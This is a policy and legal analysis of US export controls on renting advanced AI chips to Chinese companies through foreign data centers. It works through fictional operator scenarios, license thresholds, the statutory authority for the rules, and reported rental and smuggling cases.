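Selat Compute, a fictional data center company in Malaysia, wants to buy more H100s. It checks its direct customers carefully. One of them, a reseller in Singapore, rents 1,500 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 23.7 million. The reseller has Singaporean owners and refuses to name its customers because it fears that Selat will approach them directly. Selat tells the chip seller all of this.

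Selat has provided plenty of information about its checks, which show no Chinese ownership of the reseller, and on a narrow reading that may be enough. But the restriction also covers access through intermediaries, and the checks cannot rule out that the reseller serves a developer in Beijing. The seller would be wise to treat this as an unresolved red flag, because the words "cannot or will not" cover an operator that lacks the information as well as one that hides it.

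This is hard on Selat, but it doesn't make Selat guilty of anything. The presumption applies to the seller's knowledge, and the seller can wait, ask for more information or apply for a license. If the rule excused honest ignorance, a developer could evade it by buying through one discreet reseller.

Selat has several ways to address the problem:

- It can cut the reseller's share to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP. Even if all of them served one Chinese company, that alone would not exceed the threshold. If BIS adds up access by all restricted-country companies, however, a second reseller like this could put the site over the limit.
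- The reseller can show its customer list to an independent auditor, who tells Selat only whether any restricted-country companies are on it and how much computing power they use.
- The contract can forbid the reseller to serve such companies above a stated amount, and give Selat the right to inspect its records and end the service.

BIS has not said which of these would be enough. A signed promise would probably count for little if Selat's own logs showed that most connections came from Beijing.

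Selat's obligations continue after the chips arrive. According to National Law Review, the seller must warn Selat that a later change to the restricted use requires permission, and that Selat must follow the bureau's customer-checking guidance. If the reseller signs up a Beijing developer a year later and Selat learns of it, Selat may need a license, even though the chips never move. If the reseller lies convincingly and nothing else looks suspicious, Selat probably lacks knowledge in the legal sense.

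### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies that rent thousands of chips already show their banks most of what an identity check requires. Records of a developer's chip-hours can be sensitive once they leave the provider, because a competitor could use them to guess when the developer will finish its next model.

A probe that takes ten million power readings a second could help a thief as well as an inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used other physical measurements of chips to recover a neural network's design and even its weights. Rahman and Tajdari call their once-a-second readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, text or weights, but that may not be enough to protect a model. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so providers could reduce the risk by keeping only as much detail as the classifier needs,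 deleting it after a short time and passing on only the conclusion.

Foreign customers also have to consider the U.S. government, which in 2022 used foreign-intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. A German car maker might reasonably worry that a record created for AI oversight would be used for something else. The paper suggests that providers keep the details and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That protects more customers than reporting every large run, but the government then depends on the provider's judgment. For the few runs above a high threshold, a short report on every one seems better, because the provider doesn't have to decide who looks suspicious or have access to the customer's code or data.

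## When renting out chips needs an export license

Export law deals with goods, software and technology that move between countries. When a developer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia, so for years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require a license for renting out computing power. Since November 19, 2026, some large rentals have needed one, and BIS now claims that part of this requirement dates back to 2023.

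### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its explanation that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software, which an American company could let foreigners use on its server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

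This made sense while the controls were meant to keep dangerous customers from getting machines and designs. A customer in Beijing who ran a calculation on a computer in Virginia got the answer but not the computer. A separate part of the regulations covers the most dangerous customers by requiring U.S. persons to get a license to support certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, even if they ship nothing.

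With the chip controls of October 2022, the United States began trying to deny China computing power itself, which a rented chip supplies just as well as one the customer owns.

### Chips "for an entity" in China

The 2022 controls applied mainly to shipments to China, so a Chinese company could have its subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a license requirement in section 744.23(a)(3), which Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* dates to November 17, 2023. Sellers then needed a license for advanced chips that were "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, or whose ultimate parent was there, even if the chips went somewhere else.

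The Singapore subsidiary clearly could no longer buy chips for its own servers. The rule did not mention the case of a Malaysian company that buys chips for its own data center and rents them to that subsidiary. BIS had raised the possibility of further controls on rented computing, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that the agency's April 2024 corrections to the rule did not address them.

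The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement had lapsed as well.

BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered only training for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Mondaq reports that a foreign company training a model for a Chinese one risked being put on the Entity List if the model could support such uses. Being listed is a serious threat to a data center that will need more Nvidia chips next year. But the policy did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips to train an ordinary chatbot, unless there were signs that the military would use it.

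### The January and June 2026 measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets these limits, but its newer B200 does not.

The seller has to meet several conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), producing chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users, and an independent party in the United States must test the chips sold to China. The recipient needs adequate security procedures. For each product, China may not buy more than half as much computing power as American buyers receive.

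In 2009, BIS did not treat people who log in to a computer as part of an export, but for these chips it requires a list of remote users before it decides on the license. The list can go out of date quickly, since a cloud company in Shanghai will sign up new customers after the chips arrive.

In June 2026, BIS issued guidance that resolved the doubt about section 744.23. According to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, the guidance said that the license requirement for chips meant for companies from restricted countries predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never suspended the requirement. BIS also said that genuine data center operators could keep using and servicing the chips they had, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations.

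### The license for data centers

The November 2026 rule goes much further. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a license for the chips, not for the rental contract. It covers exports, reexports and transfers to foreign data centers that exceed 12 million aggregate TPP. It takes 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips to exceed that threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

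The rule covers chips that are already installed because it applies to a "transfer (in-country)", which the regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. WilmerHale quotes BIS as saying that a switch from a permitted to a prohibited end use is such a transfer. A data center in Malaysia that signs a large contract with a Chinese company is therefore transferring its chips under this definition, even though the chips don't move, and the data center needs the license.

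The rule covers data center chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content are normally exempt from U.S. export rules, but a company that knows of the restricted use can't rely on that exemption. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a license.

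No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case. On paper, this treats rentals more leniently than sales. A&O Shearman reports that an application to send B200s to China itself faces a presumption of denial, because only less powerful chips qualify for case-by-case review there. A reason for the difference is that a data center in Malaysia can cut off a customer, but a seller can't take back a chip in Shanghai.

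American companies' foreign data centers are not exempt. If an American cloud company with a data center in Japan wants to rent 400 B200s to a Chinese company there, it needs a license, just as a Japanese competitor would.

### Which customers count

The rule covers companies from Macau and 22 countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

The rule is harder to apply to a German car maker's office in Shanghai. If the office is only a branch, the customer is a company headquartered in Germany. If it is a separate Chinese subsidiary, the customer is arguably headquartered in China. Jones Day describes the rule as covering entities "located in" restricted countries, which would include the subsidiary and perhaps the branch.

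Chinese investors in a company based elsewhere cause a different problem. Suppose an AI company has its managers and offices in Singapore, but a Shenzhen fund owns 30 percent of it and appoints most of its directors. Its headquarters are outside the restricted countries, and a 30 percent shareholder is not obviously a parent. But an exporter is supposed to find out whether the data center's customers are under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to keep companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Holland & Knight concludes that "ultimate parent" seems to include control as well as ownership, so a cautious data center operator would treat the fund as this customer's parent.

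The rule covers restricted-country companies that rent the chips, as well as customers who train models for those companies or provide models to them. Otherwise, a Beijing developer could hire a contractor in Jakarta to rent the chips and do the training.

Including customers who only provide models makes the rule very broad. Suppose the contractor instead uses 400 B200s, or 14.4 million TPP, to run a chatbot for 200 business customers, three of them Chinese. If all the chips count, the data center is above the threshold. If only the share serving the three Chinese customers counts, the total may be about 216,000 TPP, less than 2 percent of the threshold. Counting only that share fits a limit on Chinese companies' computing power much better, but BIS is not known to have chosen either method.

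### Ranking videos without a license

An exporter must file a report with BIS to use the exception for commercial recommender systems. Developers must design the system only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, and customers may use it only for those purposes.

A&O Shearman notes that the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that include generative models. An online shop's software probably doesn't qualify if it ranks shoes and also writes a sentence explaining why the customer might like them. Neither does a cluster that ranks videos in the evening and trains a chatbot overnight.

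Law firms describe the exception differently, which matters for data centers that serve recommender systems alongside other uses. Suppose a site rents Chinese companies 1,000 B200s for recommender systems and 100 for a chatbot. Holland & Knight describes an exemption for the computing provided exclusively for recommender systems. Only the chatbot's 3.6 million TPP would then count, so the site would need no license. WilmerHale describes an exception for a data center that provides computing only for a recommender system. The chatbot could then disqualify the site, bringing its total to 39.6 million TPP.

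The case for exempting recommender systems is unclear. They may seem less dangerous than models that can write code or plan an attack, and Chinese apps and shops use a lot of computing for them. But a data center can't easily confirm that a customer uses its chips only for recommendations without inspecting the software. The experiments on recognizing training would help little, because developers train recommender systems too.

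### The deadline for existing customers

Data centers that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Chips already on their way to a buyer got 30 days to arrive under the earlier rules.

Operators must have the license by the deadline, so applying by then is not enough. Ordinary export license procedures give agencies up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and some delays don't count toward this limit. An operator that spent December checking its customers and applied in January could easily still be waiting on February 17, and would have to choose between suspending a customer and risking a violation.

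The requirement applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing, a term the rule does not define. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to cover anything above 12 million TPP.

More fundamentally, WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. If a Chinese company rented 500 chips in June 2026 and uses them in the same way in March 2027, neither the end use nor the end user has changed, so there may be no transfer to license. According to A&O Shearman, missing the deadline would lead to future export restrictions. Those may be effective enough, because any further chips bound for the site would need a license anyway.

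### When one customer uses more than half

BIS also used the November rule to explain the older requirement in section 744.23. BIS says chips are "for" a restricted-country company if that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. A primary user is one that uses more than 50 percent of the site's total computing. BIS says the requirement has always meant this and, according to Holland & Knight, advises companies that violated it to disclose the violation voluntarily.

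The percentage test can cover rentals far below 12 million TPP. A Chinese company that rents 51 of the 100 B200s in a small data center uses only 1.8 million TPP, but it is the primary user. Conversely, renting 5,000 chips on a campus of 100,000 far exceeds the TPP threshold but uses only 5 percent of the site.

It is unclear what BIS means by total computing, which could mean installed capacity or capacity in use. Suppose a site rents out only 1,200 of its 2,000 chips, 700 of them to a Chinese company. That company rents 35 percent of the installed capacity and 58 percent of the capacity in use. An operator could also bring a customer's share below half by adding chips for other customers.

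National Law Review criticizes BIS for applying its interpretation retroactively, after companies had built businesses on the assumption that renting out the chips was lawful.

BIS's reading is plausible for some arrangements. If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 chips because a Chinese developer has promised to rent all of them for five years, it is natural to say the company bought the chips for the developer. The words "for an entity" give much less support to the 50 percent line. A company that rented out 55 percent of its capacity in 2024 could fairly argue that it had no way of knowing about this limit, and courts are reluctant to let agencies punish people under an interpretation they could not have foreseen. Civil cases generally have to begin within five years, so shipments from late 2023 remain open to enforcement until late 2028.

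### Licenses for five countries and monthly reports

Advanced chips and servers now also need a license to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands within those countries, regardless of how the buyer plans to use them. BIS considers these countries likely places for the hardware to be diverted to prohibited users. Its review takes into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Department can add more countries. The United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, but preapproved companies are exempt.

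Shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need this license. The exporter has to file monthly reports instead. National Law Review lists what goes into them:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, product number and export classification
- its TPP and the quantity
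- the date of the transaction

A report is due on the first business day of the following month. If an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary received 2,000 B200s in January 2027, the exporter would report them by Monday, February 1.

These reports should give BIS a fairly complete record of the advanced chips that American-owned data centers in the five countries receive. BIS could use the record for inspections. If it knows that a building should contain 2,000 B200s, an official can visit and count them. But the record would contain little about who rents the chips and nothing about the size or dates of a training run. The reporting duty proposed in 2024 would have mostly covered renters and their training runs rather than chip deliveries.

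### A Malaysian site with 2,000 chips

Suppose that Selat Compute, the fictional Malaysian operator, has one data center with 2,000 B200s. Each chip has a TPP of 36,000, so the aggregate TPP is 72 million. Selat's only restricted-country customer is a Singapore subsidiary of a developer in Beijing.

| Chips rented to the subsidiary | Aggregate TPP | Share of the site | License because of the rental? |
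|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.8 million | 15% | No |
| 350 | 12.6 million | 17.5% | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 1,100 | 39.6 million | 55% | Yes, under section 744.24 and, on BIS's reading, section 744.23 |

If Selat ordered the chips after the rule took effect, the seller needed the Malaysian license to ship them, regardless of the subsidiary. If the chips arrived in 2025, the seller didn't need that license. If Selat were American-owned, the seller would only have to file the monthly report, as long as it had no reason to expect a rental above the threshold.

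The subsidiary first rents 300 chips. Selat needs no license for this, although the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence apply to rentals of any size. The subsidiary can rent only 33 more B200s before reaching the threshold.

The subsidiary then asks for 350 chips. Selat has to get a license before it gives the subsidiary access to the additional chips, even though the data center has plenty. In the application, Selat would probably have to explain who the customer is and what the chips are for. It could avoid needing a license by offering 333 chips, or by confirming that the subsidiary only ranks products for an online shop and having the exception report filed.

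Crossing the threshold can complicate every later delivery to the site, including chips for Selat's other customers. The rule applies to any chips destined for a data center that is providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies, even if the new chips are for someone else. If Selat orders 200 more B200s for a Malaysian bank while it is renting 350 to the Chinese subsidiary, the text requires a license under section 744.24 for the bank's chips.

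Finally, the subsidiary wants 1,100 chips, which is more than half of the site, so on BIS's reading the older requirement also applies. Selat may face a harder review, because BIS generally presumes it will deny licenses for chips as powerful as the B200 when they are for Chinese companies. If the subsidiary had been renting 1,100 chips since 2024, the company that sold them to Selat would also have to consider whether it had known about the arrangement and whether it should disclose it.

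If two unrelated Chinese companies rented 600 chips each, neither would be the primary user, even though together they rented 60 percent of the site. Each company's 21.6 million TPP would still be well above the threshold in section 744.24.

Selat is a foreign company, so BIS can't easily collect a fine from it. But if Selat ignores the rule, BIS can add it to the Entity List or tell chip sellers that their shipments to it need a license. An operator that expects to replace its chips every few years has good reason to comply.

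### Does the Export Control Reform Act allow this?

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. Like the regulations, it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS has long required licenses based on use. For example, a machine tool may need a license for a missile factory but not for a car factory. On this view, section 744.24 is another such control, with the chip as the item and supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies as the end use.

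The opposing argument is that BIS is regulating a service but calling it a transfer of goods. The Act covers activities that don't involve moving items only when U.S. persons carry them out in connection with specified weapons or foreign military intelligence. It would be odd for Congress to set these limits if BIS could already regulate a Malaysian company's contract with a Chinese online shop.

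BIS's use of the term "remote end user" makes this problem worse. If everyone who rents a chip is an end user, then renting to a new customer is a transfer to a new end user, and a busy cloud provider makes thousands of transfers a day. In the five countries where transfers now need a license regardless of use, the provider could need one for each new customer. BIS has not claimed this, but it needs to explain why the definition doesn't imply it.

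BIS's earlier advice also makes the new rule harder to defend in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They still give some weight to an interpretation that the agency has held consistently, and BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing isn't subject to the regulations. BIS could answer that the old opinion dealt with the service to the user, whereas the new rule deals with the supply of chips to the provider. Legal 500 similarly finds that the rule narrows the old position without overturning it.

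BIS's authority seems strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data center it knows will serve large Chinese customers, because that is an export with a known purpose. It is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the customer changes. It is weakest for the existing arrangements with the February deadline, where even the customer may be the same.

A court may not decide the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the usual federal rulemaking requirements and from the law companies normally use to challenge a rule in court. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, either before or after BIS penalized it. But a chip seller that depends on BIS for hundreds of licenses has reason to avoid a lawsuit, and a Malaysian data center may decide that dropping one customer is cheaper than suing.

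### The Remote Access Security Act

Before issuing the rule, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, in addition to exports, reexports and transfers. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill passed the House partly because the chip controls had exposed what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority.

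WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS went ahead without the law it had asked for. The request could suggest that BIS lacked the authority, but an agency may also want Congress to confirm a power it believes it has, especially when companies might challenge it. The bill is also broader than the November rule, because it would cover any controlled item and would not require a transfer. Courts usually give little weight to an unpassed bill when interpreting an older law, so the vote weakens BIS's case less than its own 2009 advice does.

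The Senate version is more specific about the dangers it targets, such as models for offensive cyber operations. If BIS could act only against such dangers, a limit of 12 million TPP on all Chinese companies might exceed its authority, since many would be running translation programs or customer service chatbots. If the dangers are only examples, the two versions would probably work much the same way.

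Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless the defense bill includes similar language, supporters would have to start again in the new Congress. A law passed now would remove most of the doubt about future licenses, but it would not necessarily settle what the words "for an entity" meant in 2023.

### Chips inside the United States

Suppose Qinghe, the fictional Chinese developer, rents 20,000 H100s from the American provider Prairie Cloud. The chips' aggregate TPP is about 317 million, 26 times the November threshold. Prairie Cloud needs a license if the chips are in Malaysia, but apparently not if they are in Virginia.

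Law firms base this conclusion on the rule's wording. Chips that stay in Virginia have not been exported, and a change of customer there is not an in-country transfer, because the definition of that term refers to a foreign country. National Law Review also cites the phrases "foreign data center" and "data centers outside of the United States" elsewhere in the rule. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on "non-U.S. data centers", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS's reference to "overseas data centers".

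Other laws still bar Prairie Cloud from dealing with customers under financial sanctions and, because it is a U.S. person, from knowingly supporting a foreign military intelligence service. Qinghe's download of its weights from Virginia is an export of software or technology. Since the repeal of the control on closed weights, that export usually needs a license only if the recipient or the intended use is prohibited.

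The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power that they aren't allowed to buy, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether it comes from Malaysia or Virginia. Defenders of the gap can point out that a data center in Virginia is under American jurisdiction, so investigators can get a court order and the government can make the provider close the account. Chinese customers who rent there also pay American companies. But easier access to the provider only helps if the government knows there is something to investigate, and Prairie Cloud has no general duty to tell it about Qinghe's run.

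The rule on linked data centers may close a small part of the gap. Suppose Prairie Cloud rents a Chinese company 300 B200s in Malaysia and 100 in Virginia, and operates the two sites as a single pool with 14.4 million TPP. National Law Review notes that the definition of linked data centers includes sites connected only digitally. If the American site counts toward the total, Prairie Cloud needs a license for the chips in Malaysia. If only foreign sites count, it needs no license and could rent the customer any number of additional chips in Virginia.

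The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap completely, because everything in the United States is subject to the export regulations. BIS would then have to decide whether a foreign company needs a license to use computers in the United States. BIS could start by requiring a report for the largest rentals and a license only for customers it already considers dangerous.

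## What is known about foreign training on rented American chips

Qinghe and Selat are fictional, but real Chinese companies have rented American chips in the United States and abroad. No known court record or government report describes a model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips. The public evidence comes mostly from news reports with unnamed sources, and partly from companies defending their business as legal. Court records are stronger evidence, but the known cases are about smuggling.

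| Case | Best public evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance renting from Oracle in the United States | Two unnamed sources | Whether ByteDance trained large models there |
| ByteDance renting from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia | Unnamed sources; statements by Aolani and Nvidia | Whether the largest planned cluster exists |
| Alibaba and ByteDance training in Southeast Asia | News reports, including an unnamed data center executive | Which chips they used |
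| Megaspeed | Official statement about a criminal investigation | Whether any chips went to China |
| Smuggling cases | Two guilty pleas; otherwise untested charges | How much smuggling goes undetected |

### ByteDance and Oracle in the United States

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had been renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for AI computing. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, sought a similar deal with other cloud providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States.

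This was legal because the chips would not leave the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

The 2024 proposal would have required Oracle to verify ByteDance's identity and report any ByteDance training run it knew was above the size threshold. Oracle would not have had to report smaller runs or computing for TikTok's users. The November 2026 rule apparently doesn't cover the arrangement, but the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a license for it.

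Under the 2024 proposal, an American subsidiary of Alibaba or Tencent that rented out chips would have been a U.S. cloud provider, so it would have had to report large training runs by its parent company.

### Renting in Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia

The largest known deal would let ByteDance use about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster*, a Tom's Hardware article that relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes 500 racks worth about $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the racks, and the server maker Aivres would supply them. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia.

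At 36,000 TPP per chip, the Malaysian cluster would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.3 billion, 108 times the November threshold. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days.

Aolani's existing business is better documented than the planned cluster. According to The Decoder, Aolani has leased servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The company told the Journal that it follows all export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Nvidia said that the rules allow such clouds "by design". Reuters said in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* that it could not immediately verify the plan for the larger cluster. The Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the cluster for research outside China and to meet global customer demand.

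The new cluster would be worth 25 times the roughly $100 million in hardware that Aolani said it was operating with. Tom's Hardware notes that it isn't clear who would pay. If ByteDance's promise to rent the chips financed the purchase, or if ByteDance used more than half of the data center, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" a Chinese company and had needed a license since 2023. But BIS announced its more-than-half test only in November 2026, and Nvidia had seen no legal problem with the deal.

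Under the November rule, the seller needs a license to ship these chips, and Aolani needs one if it has already installed them and wants to keep serving ByteDance at this scale. The exception for recommender systems would not cover general AI research. The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered the deal, because nothing suggests that Aolani is a U.S. provider or resells a U.S. provider's capacity. Its investors include a Singapore venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

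Two outlets reported in general terms that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, but they disagree about which chips were used. TechSpot mentions chips related to the H100 and A100. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China that performs about a seventh as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. The difference matters legally because the H20's TPP is only about 2,400, so a cluster of H20s might not count toward the November threshold.

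TechSpot adds that leasing restricted chips overseas to Chinese customers would have violated the Diffusion Rule. That is too broad, because a training run below the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could have gone ahead on chips that were already installed.

Zuhair, of the technology site Wccftech, relayed a Financial Times report that Tencent was renting Blackwell chips, apparently in Japan. Japan is not among the five countries that now need a license for every shipment, so it would need one only if the data center exceeded the threshold for Chinese customers.

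American companies compete for this business too. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. The 2024 proposal would have covered these rentals if the American company itself provided them, but generally not if a foreign subsidiary did. The November rule covers both cases.

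It is unclear how much of Malaysia's computing capacity serves Chinese AI developers. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) cites industry and government sources who said that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of the capacity in Johor, the country's main data center region. A source familiar with DayOne, a large operator there, said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of DayOne's bookings and used general-purpose processors rather than AI chips. The source also listed Oracle among DayOne's largest customers.

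That doesn't rule out further Chinese use, because Oracle has customers of its own. Oracle's relationship with ByteDance made Johor the world's second-largest AI hub, according to *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025). A building owner who lists Oracle as a tenant may therefore be housing chips that ByteDance uses.

### The Megaspeed investigation

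Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, began in 2023 as the offshore business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia* relays a New York Times report that Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. The processors went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN.

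The U.S. Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, which also relays the Times's reporting, says that American officials visited a Malaysian data center belonging to Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, that September. The officials found some chips still in their boxes and suspected that these were bound for China, but had no firm proof.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that department agents inspected Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. It later said that it had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. Stopping sales is compatible with that statement, since a seller can drop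 a customer as a precaution.

The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reported in November 2026 that the authorities had disclosed no charges. Megaspeed called its business "legitimate and lawful" and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, in a statement quoted in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

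Megaspeed is suspected of sending the chips to China without a license and of renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia. Sending them would have been illegal throughout, while renting them was ordinarily legal until November 2026, unless the chips were "for" one of those customers. If 7Road or another Chinese company was still Megaspeed's ultimate parent, the advanced chips Megaspeed bought after November 17, 2023 needed licenses even if they stayed in Malaysia.

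The 2024 proposal would have produced a report about Megaspeed's customers only if Megaspeed was reselling an American provider's capacity. The November rule would have required a seller to find out how Megaspeed checked its customers and, whatever it found, to get a license to ship the chips to Malaysia or Indonesia.

On November 23, 2026, the government put Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that his department and several others had wanted this for months, but the Commerce Department controlled the decision. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary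 Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed. Raj reports in *Explained* that the board reinstated him eleven days later. American officials suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, but the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. The scandal probably affected when BIS issued the November rule, but it is not evidence about where the chips went.

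### What the smuggling cases show

The firmest evidence comes from a smuggling case in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors allege that other members of the network bought chips through straw buyers and relabeled them with the name of a fake company. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

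The largest alleged scheme involves an unnamed Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of the servers to China in a few weeks of 2025. They allegedly showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left. One defendant was a senior vice president and board member of the manufacturer. The charges have not been proven.

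In a Florida case, prosecutors say a company registered as a real estate business was a front for sending 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports that law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

A seller's checks apparently worked in another case. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a $170 million order for 750 servers in the name of a Thai company. The sale fell through after the chip manufacturer could not confirm who would use the chips.

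The November rule relies heavily on such checks by sellers, and the evidence on them is mixed. They prevented a sale in the Thai case, but the $2.5 billion case suggests that insiders and staged inspections can defeat them. The new license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand would have let BIS examine orders openly bound for those countries, but not orders for chips that the Texas network allegedly bought in the name of American customers.

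The government says it has charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. No known prosecution concerns chip rental alone.

### How much computing power China gets from each source

The estimates below are in H100-equivalents. They cover different periods and partly overlap, so they do not add up to a single total.

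| Source of computing power | Estimate | How researchers estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad or from foreign clouds | 670,000 to 9 million | Upper and lower bounds, starting from what large cloud providers own |
| Bought lawfully or made in China, end of 2025 | About 1 million | Chip sales, converted from a share of the world total |
| Smuggled through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million; median 660,000 | Indictments and press reports, adjusted for undetected smuggling |
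| Huawei's production in 2026 | 140,000 to 880,000 | Two separate production estimates |

The figure for rented chips is by far the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from Epoch AI data showing that large American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It subtracts what American AI developers rent and examines how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using. It mainly concludes that nobody outside the providers knows, and that the providers are not known to tell the government. Because the calculation starts from American companies, it may leave out clouds like Aolani.

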